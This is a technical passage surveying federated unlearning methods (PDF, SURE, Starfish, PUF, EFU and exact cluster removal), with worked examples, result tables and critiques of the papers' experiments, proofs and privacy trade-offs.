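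*Guaranteeing Data Privacy in Federated Unlearning with Dynamic User Participation* (2024) analyses how to choose the cluster size. Larger clusters generally converge faster in training and unlearning, but more clients have to retrain when one leaves. If 1,000 clients form clusters of 100, the other 99 clients in the cluster have to retrain. Clusters of 10 reduce this to nine, but each cluster has only about a hundredth of the data to train on. The server also has to form the clusters before it knows who will leave.

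In *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026), the server chooses individual clients for the repair after a request arrives. The method, PDF, selects clients whose past updates agreed with the overall direction of training but had little in common with the target client's updates. The agreement should help preserve the model's accuracy, and the low overlap should keep the repair from reteaching the model what it learned from the target client.

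During training, the server keeps a short history of each client's updates to the last layer, which turns the model's internal features into class scores. Whenever a client takes part, the server scales its update for this layer to length 1, adds it to a running total, and records how closely its direction matched that round's combined update. Rounds in certain phases count 1.7 times as much, because research on "critical learning periods" suggests that updates in these phases have unusually lasting effects. PDF identifies these phases by a rise in the size of the clients' gradients.

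When a client leaves, each retained client $i$ gets the score

$$\beta s_i + (1-\beta)(1-c_i)$$

where $s_i$ is its average agreement with the global updates and $c_i$ is the similarity between its past direction and the target client's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator chooses $\beta$. Suppose client A has an agreement of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8, while client B has 0.7 and 0.3. With $\beta$ at 0.5, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.70, so the server prefers B. With $\beta$ at 0.9, which favours accuracy over forgetting, A wins by 0.83 to 0.70.

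To build PDF's histories, the server has to see each client's own last-layer update and calculate its direction, so PDF doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation. However, it needs little storage. For ResNet-18 with ten classes, each client's history takes about 20 kB, so a million clients would need about 20 GB, compared with an estimated 100 TB for FedRecover.

### Results with 25 clients

Nguyen and Pham trained models with 64 clients, one of which had deliberately mislabelled its data. The server then removed that client and had the 25 highest-scoring clients train for 20 rounds. The table shows the results for $\beta = 0.5$, with the retraining figure first and the PDF figure second.

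| Dataset | Spread of data | Accuracy on forgotten data | Accuracy on retained data | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (clothing) | Very uneven | 0.4% / 0.7% | 88.2% / 86.0% | 50.3% / 50.0% |
| FMNIST (clothing) | Less uneven | 0.9% / 0.3% | 90.5% / 89.4% | 50.2% / 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Very uneven | 6.9% / 0.0% | 55.3% / 54.5% | 55.6% / 54.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Less uneven | 0.7% / 1.1% | 86.9% / 82.8% | 52.2% / 51.8% |
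| CIFAR-100 | Very uneven | 0.3% / 0.9% | 55.2% / 48.4% | 51.4% / 52.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Less uneven | 0.6% / 0.9% | 58.9% / 54.2% | 62.2% / 52.4% |

The retrained models score close to zero on the forgotten data, although they classify most clothing correctly, so the first accuracy column must measure agreement with the false labels. A low value means the model doesn't repeat the attacker's false labels. But the comparison leaves out the model before unlearning, and one bad client among 64 may have had little effect on it. Accuracy on retained data is better evidence. On CIFAR-100, PDF was 5 to 7 percentage points below retraining but 6 to 7 points above the best of the other unlearning methods, which included FOUL and FedEraser.

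Using more than 25 clients helped little. On very uneven FMNIST data, accuracy on the retained data was 79.3% with 10 clients, 86.0% with 25 and 86.4% with 35.

The ranking matters most when clients' data differ widely. On very uneven CIFAR-10 data, choosing the 25 lowest-scoring clients instead reduced accuracy on the retained data from 54.5% to 41.1%. With less uneven data, the same change reduced it by only about one percentage point. Nguyen and Pham did not test 25 clients chosen at random, so the experiments show that a bad choice lowers accuracy, but not how much better PDF's ranking is than random selection.

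They report that PDF reduces communication by about 69% compared with retraining, but both totals include the original training. On CIFAR-10, two methods that need no clients for unlearning total 214.7 GB, which must be the original training alone. Subtracting it leaves 45 GB for PDF's unlearning and 631 GB for retraining. This comparison favours PDF, because the original training used only 16 clients per round while retraining used all the retained clients. Retraining with 16 clients per round would presumably need about as much communication as the original training, and PDF would then save 79%.

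For phones, the main difficulty is that the chosen clients have to be available. If 40% of the 63 retained clients were online, the server would have to take all of them (about 25), whatever their scores. PDF's ranking is therefore more useful in a large federation, where the server can choose among many available clients.

### Unlearning when the client holds only the first layers

A weak client has less to compute if it holds only part of the model. In split federated learning, the client runs the first layers on its data and sends the outputs (activations) to a server. The server runs the remaining layers and returns the gradients that the client needs to train its part. The server keeps a separate copy of the later layers for each client. At the end of a round, the system averages the client parts and the server parts separately. However, the client has to stay connected for every batch.

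*Split Federated Unlearning* (October 2026) examines whether such a system can forget by changing only the client part, only the server part or both. Its main measure, the average gap, is the mean difference from a reference model across four figures: accuracy on retained, forgotten and test data, and the success of a membership inference attack. For a client-only update, the reference is a model in which only the client part was retrained. The server part of that reference still contains everything it learned from the forgotten data, so a small gap doesn't mean that the updated model has forgotten anything.

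The table shows results for removing one class of images from all clients. SURE is the paper's own unlearning method.

| Dataset and model | Part changed | Accuracy on forgotten class: reference | SURE | Test accuracy: reference | SURE | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits), LeNet | Client | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 0.18 |
| MNIST (digits), LeNet | Server | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.06 |
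| MNIST (digits), LeNet | Both | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Client | 33.7% | 41.6% | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.13 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Server | 0.0% | 0.2% | 69.5% | 71.2% | 1.56 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Both | 0.0% | 0.1% | 69.6% | 71.3% | 1.15 |

On MNIST, a client-only update has a gap of just 0.18 points, but the model still correctly classifies 99.4% of the digits it was supposed to forget. Its higher test accuracy is also a sign of failure, because the test set includes the forgotten digit and a model that had really forgotten it could score only about 90%.

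Removing a client who held all the examples of one digit gave a similar result. After retraining only the client part, the model still classified 97% of that client's images correctly, compared with 0% after retraining the server part or both. This is probably because the frozen later layers can still recognise the digit, and retraining the first layers makes them produce the features those layers need. On CIFAR-10, retraining only the client part removed most of a departing client's influence, leaving 5.6% accuracy on its data with ResNet-18. Client-only unlearning can therefore work, but an operator can't rely on it.

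In all these tests, changing only the server part removed the forgotten class from the model's predictions. But the first layers still contain what they learned from the deleted data, so the paper treats retraining both parts as the ideal.

SURE resembles a more selective version of NoT. It estimates how much each parameter matters for the forgotten and the retained data, picks the layer that matters most for the forgotten data, and multiplies that layer's parameters by different factors. A parameter with an importance of 0.9 for the forgotten data and 0.1 for the retained data gets a factor of −0.54, which flips its sign. If its importance for the retained data is 0.8 instead, the factor is 0.66. The retained clients then train for up to 40 rounds. To estimate importance, the target client has to run its data through the model before it leaves, which NoT doesn't require.

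On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, removing a client with SURE needed 218 GB of communication when it changed both the client and server parts of the model, and 112 GB when it changed only the server part. Divided among nine retained clients, 112 GB is about 12 GB each. If nearly all of that is activations, uploading it would take almost two hours at the average mobile speed.

A server-only update could in principle need much less client work. The client part doesn't change, so it produces the same activations for the same images in every round. Each retained client could upload these activations once and go offline while the server did the rest. This was not tested in the experiments, and it would rule out random changes to the training images. The server would also have to store every retained client's activations, which may reveal the original images.

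## Unlearning when the server cannot see updates: Starfish and PUF

Most unlearning methods need to know what the target client contributed, but secure aggregation hides this from the server. Protecting clients' updates therefore makes it harder to honour their later removal requests. The operator can address this by storing the training history in a form that no single server can read, or by letting the departing client submit its own removal as part of an ordinary sum of client updates.

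### What each method needs to see

| What the server needs | Methods | With ordinary secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Every client's updates | FedRecover, FedEraser, PDF | Don't work |
| The target client's updates | Subtraction with distillation, DPUL, FAUN, FedUP | Don't work unless the client supplies its updates |
| Only global models | NoT, SIFU, retraining from scratch | Work |

Even if a method needs only the target client's updates, the server must keep every client's updates until someone leaves. SIFU needs only the global models if clients calculate their own influence and report it honestly.

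Ng and colleagues also list a method that needs no client at deletion time, because the server reconstructs part of the training trajectory.

Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024) surveyed federated unlearning and found that most methods have the target client do the unlearning, since it holds both its raw data and its own updates. This works with secure aggregation, but only while the client is still available.

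### Starfish: a history split between two servers

Starfish, the system in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024), adapts FedRecover to two servers that must not collude.

1. During training, each client splits every update into two shares and sends one to each server. It does the same with the update's length and with a threshold for later checks. The servers reveal only the combined update and store the shares.
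2. When a client asks to leave, the servers choose which rounds to replay.
3. They estimate the retained clients' updates in those rounds by calculating on the shares.
4. At regular intervals, they check the estimates and ask clients for real updates where an estimate looks wrong.

To choose the rounds, the servers calculate the cosine similarity between the target client's update and the change in the global model. Suppose the target's update was (4, 3), split into the shares (9, −2) and (−5, 5), and the global model changed by (5, 0). The global models are public, so each server can calculate the dot product of its own share and (5, 0). The results, 45 and −25, add up to 20, the dot product of the full update and the model change. Dividing 20 by the product of the two vectors' lengths, 5 × 5, gives a similarity of 0.8.

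The servers keep the rounds with the highest similarity, which Liu and colleagues regard as the rounds where the target client mattered most. By default, the servers keep 60% of the rounds, or 24 out of 40. The replay omits the other rounds for every client, so it also loses the retained clients' contributions from those rounds.

Clients could calculate the similarity themselves, but Liu and colleagues reject this because an attacker could falsify it to protect a backdoor. But the servers still rely on each client to report the length of its update, and a false length would also distort the similarity. Starfish's security analysis assumes that everyone follows the protocol, so it does not cover this case.

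### Estimating and correcting on shares

FedRecover corrects each stored gradient for the distance between the original and the recovered model. Starfish's printed formula instead multiplies the stored gradient by an approximate inverse of the Hessian, without using that distance. In the five-client example, the recovered model is at 1.0 after the first round, and the honest clients' stored gradients for the second round average 9.8. The curvature is 1, so the formula moves the model to 1.0 − 9.8 = −8.8, the same wrong result as replaying the old updates unchanged. The experimental results were much better than that, so either the code differs from the formula or the real updates from clients corrected the error.

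The threshold check also looks poorly calibrated. In each training round, a client reports a value that 40% of its gradient entries exceed, and the servers use the client's highest reported value as its threshold. They later request a real update if even one entry of an estimate exceeds the threshold. In a network with many thousands of entries, almost every estimate should fail this test. FedRecover set its threshold so that at most one entry in a million exceeded it.

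### What the bound on the distance proves

Liu and colleagues call the removal "certified" because they prove a limit on the distance between the recovered model $\hat{w}_s$, after $s$ replayed rounds, and the retrained model $w_t$ at the corresponding point:

$$\lVert \hat{w}_s - w_t \rVert \le 2\sqrt{\eta\left[\frac{1}{\mu} + \frac{1}{\sigma(\mu-2)}\right]\big[F(w_0) - F(w^*)\big]\,s}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\sigma$ is the share of rounds kept, and $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the loss $F$. The last bracket is the difference in loss between the initial model and the best possible one. Keeping more rounds lowers the bound at a given $s$, but replaying four times as many rounds doubles it, whereas FedRecover's bound levels off.

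The proof bounds how far each model can move from their common starting point and adds the two distances. A similar bound would hold for the original model, which started from the same point and from which nothing has been removed, so the result is very weak evidence of removal. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss with $\mu$ above 2, which rules out neural networks. It assumes that the servers use the gradient at the recovered model, which only the clients could calculate.

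### Five hours of preparation and one hour of unlearning

Liu and colleagues tested Starfish with 20 clients, 40 rounds of training and small image classifiers. The table shows what the two servers, connected by a fast local network, needed to remove one client. Most of the work is preparation, in which the servers create the random helper values for calculating on shares.

| | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
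|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | 5.2 hours | 6.2 hours | 9.4 hours |
| Preparation traffic | 3.5 TB | 4.1 TB | 6.1 TB |
| Unlearning time | 1.0 hour | 1.3 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Unlearning traffic | 66 GB | 78 GB | 114 GB |

For one replayed round on the digits, the threshold check took 104 seconds, while estimating the updates took less than 2. If almost every estimate fails the check, the operator could save most of that time by skipping it and requesting real updates on a fixed schedule.

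Storage also grows because a share uses 8 bytes per entry, so the 400 GB history in the FedRecover example would take 800 GB on each server. Retained clients do far less work than the servers. With the default settings, each client supplies about ten real updates for corrections and a few more to start the estimates, compared with 40 for retraining.

Liu and colleagues report that error rates and attack success with Starfish were close to FedRecover's. Backdoor and membership inference attacks succeeded slightly more often after Starfish than after retraining, but less often than after FedEraser. Starfish saved clients fewer rounds than FedRecover did. It is a plausible option for two well-equipped organisations with a few dozen clients, but the servers' work grows with the number of clients and the size of the model.

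### PUF: a last update with the sign reversed

*Federated Unlearning Made Practical* (Mora, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) presents PUF, a method that needs no stored history. The departing client trains on its data one last time, as in any other round. The system then reverses the sign of the client's update, enlarges it and adds it to the other clients' updates. This pushes the model away from what it would learn from the departing client's data. The remaining clients then repair the side effects through ordinary training.

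Either the server or the client can reverse the sign. If the client does it, the server needs only the sum. Take the earlier masking example, in which clients 1, 2 and 3 had the updates 1, 2 and 3 and uploaded 20, 19 and 67. If client 3 wants to leave, it masks −3 instead of 3:

$$-3 - 82 - 54 = -139, \text{ which becomes } 61$$

The server adds 20, 19 and 61 and gets 100, which becomes 0. This is the correct result, 1 + 2 − 3, and the server has not seen client 3's update. Mora and colleagues did not test PUF with secure aggregation, but the arithmetic is the same.

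Gradient ascent has the same aim, but the loss it increases has no upper limit, so the client's updates can grow out of control. PUF avoids this because the client trains normally and reverses only the result.

Mora and colleagues multiplied the reversed update by 20 in a round with ten clients. They also tested a special round with only the departing client and a factor of 2. The two versions have the same effect when clients hold equal amounts of data, because averaging over ten clients divides the factor of 20 by ten. Secure aggregation can't hide the update in the special round when only one client leaves, because the sum is that client's update.

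### Results and recovery rounds

The next table covers the version that uses an ordinary round. "Recovery" counts the rounds until the model first exceeded the retrained model's test accuracy. Each figure is an average over ten runs, each with a different client leaving.

| Data and model | Accuracy on forgotten data: original | Retraining | PUF | NoT | Recovery: PUF | NoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
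| CIFAR-100, even, ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 58.0% | 62.4% | 70.5% | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-100, uneven, ResNet-18 | 62.9% | 33.5% | 33.7% | 43.3% | 8.0 | 12.8 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven, ResNet-18 | 88.6% | 81.1% | 82.2% | 84.3% | 13.1 | 16.9 |
| CIFAR-100, uneven, transformer | 84.3% | 57.8% | 59.5% | 67.9% | 17.0 | 15.5 |

PUF came closer to retraining than NoT in all four settings. This may be partly because NoT changes the model in the same way regardless of which client leaves. Retraining took 200 rounds for ResNet-18 but only 50 for the transformer, which started from a pre-trained model, so PUF saved much less on the transformer. When two clients left at once, PUF on ResNet-18 again needed 8 rounds, and its accuracy on the forgotten data differed from the retrained model's by an average of 2.9 percentage points.

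An operator without a retrained model cannot use the same stopping rule. The tests also used at most ten clients. In a round with 1,000 clients, the factor would have to be 2,000 to move the model as far. One client among 1,000 has less influence to remove, so a smaller factor might be enough, but Mora and colleagues did not test this.

PUF requires the departing client to be online for one more round and willing to train. That is a modest demand of a user who has just asked for their data to be deleted, but PUF can't help if the phone is already lost. It also can't remove an attacker under secure aggregation, because the server would have to rely on the attacker to reverse its own update.

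### Would a norm bound contain the damage?

An untargeted attacker would also send a large update that points away from the other clients' updates, so under secure aggregation the server can't tell whether a client is leaving or attacking. Defences that check direction don't solve this. RFLPA, which applies FLTrust's rule to hidden updates, would normally give a reversed update a trust score of zero, which would cancel the unlearning.

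A norm bound limits the damage from a false departure, as it does for any other attack, but it also stops PUF from working as tested. If the bound is 1.5 times the length of a typical update, as in RoFL, a departing client with a typical update can scale its reversed update by at most 1.5. It would need to take part in 14 rounds to reach a total factor of 20, and nobody has tested whether the removal works when spread over several rounds.

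The server could instead allow a larger norm for clients that announce their departure, which would reveal who is leaving but not what they send. Attackers would also announce departures to get the larger allowance. In the five-client example with a bound of 2, a 20-fold allowance would let the attacker send 40 and raise the mean to 8.8. In the RoFL tests, a 30-fold enlargement was enough to plant a backdoor. The operator could grant each client the allowance only once, which helps if fake clients are hard to register.

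*Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* uses such an announcement. Departing devices encrypt their past contributions and mark them with −1, while the others mark their new gradients with 1. The server subtracts or adds the encrypted values accordingly. Subtracting old updates can still damage the model, even when they are encrypted.

### EFU: hiding that anyone is leaving

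Some clients may not want the server to know that they are leaving, or may fear that it will ignore their request. *EFU* (Mohammadi, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2025) addresses both concerns with functional encryption, which lets the server decrypt only an agreed result, here the sum of the round's updates. Each client supplies part of the decryption key, so the server can't decrypt anything if it leaves out one client's update. For the same reason, a phone that drops out would block the whole round.

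To reduce the encryption work, a client rounds its parameters to 64 shared values and encrypts only those. It also sends an unencrypted list that assigns each parameter to one of the 64 values, so the server can see which rounded parameters are equal. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that the encrypted values don't let the server distinguish learning from unlearning, but the proof doesn't cover this list.

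When one of ten clients removed a class from a CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy on that class was 13.1%, compared with 13.7% after retraining. Accuracy on the other classes was 92.4%, compared with 94.8%. For removing individual images, Mohammadi and colleagues report only accuracy on retained data, which doesn't show that the model forgot anything. They did not test removing a whole client. Unlearning took ten rounds, so EFU requires a departing phone to stay much longer than PUF does.

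EFU assumes that clients are honest. Its main guarantee is that the server cannot leave out unlearning updates, but this also prevents the server from leaving out poisoned updates if some clients are dishonest.

### Exact removal from federated clusters

The conflict is milder when clients' contributions don't depend on one another. In *Machine Unlearning of Federated Clusters*, Pan, Sima and colleagues (2022) studied clustering, which sorts data points into groups around a few centres. Each client chooses centres from its own points, assigns each centre to a cell of a fixed grid, and counts how many of its points belong to each centre. The server receives the total count per cell through secure aggregation and finds the final centres from those totals.

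| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Client 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Client 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1 |

If client 3 leaves, its counts become zero, the clients repeat the secure sum, and the server clusters the new totals (3, 4, 3, 0). The result has the same distribution as if client 3 had never taken part, because clients 1 and 2 chose their centres without any information from client 3. In a neural network, by contrast, every update depends on a model that all clients have helped train.

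The retained clients don't have to recalculate anything, but they must be online for the new sum. A fine grid has an enormous number of cells, so clients compress their counts before sending them. With 100 clients and ten centres each, a client sends 2,000 numbers, however many cells there are.

When a client deletes a single point, it has to choose new centres only if that point was a centre. Across seven datasets, this made random deletions about 84 times as fast as retraining on average. If the point was not a centre, the algorithm as printed leaves the client's counts unchanged, so one count still includes the deleted point. The client would have to correct that count for the removal to be exact.

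Exact removal can also expose the client that leaves, because the difference between the old and new totals, (0, 0, 5, 1), is client 3's counts. If the operator waits until several clients want to leave and removes them together, the server can compute only their combined counts.

Other clients may be able to do the same. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026) examines systems that keep a large pre-trained network fixed and train only a linear classifier on top. The server can fit this classifier from sums over the clients' data and delete a contribution exactly by subtracting it from those sums. A participating client can work out the sums by submitting small changes and watching how the classifier responds.

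Suppose the classifier has one weight, which the server calculates as $b/a$, where $a$ and $b$ are sums over all clients and $a$ also includes a fixed penalty. The weight starts at 2. The attacker adds 5 to $b$ and sees the weight rise to 2.5, so $a$ must be 10 and $b$ must have been 20. It withdraws the change and waits for a deletion, after which the weight is 1.5. Adding 4 to $b$ now raises the weight to 2, so $a$ is 8 and $b$ was 12. The deleted client had therefore contributed 2 to $a$ and 8 to $b$. The attacker doesn't need to know the penalty, because it cancels out when the two values of $a$ are subtracted. The attacker can also reverse the deletion by submitting 2 and 8 as its own contribution.
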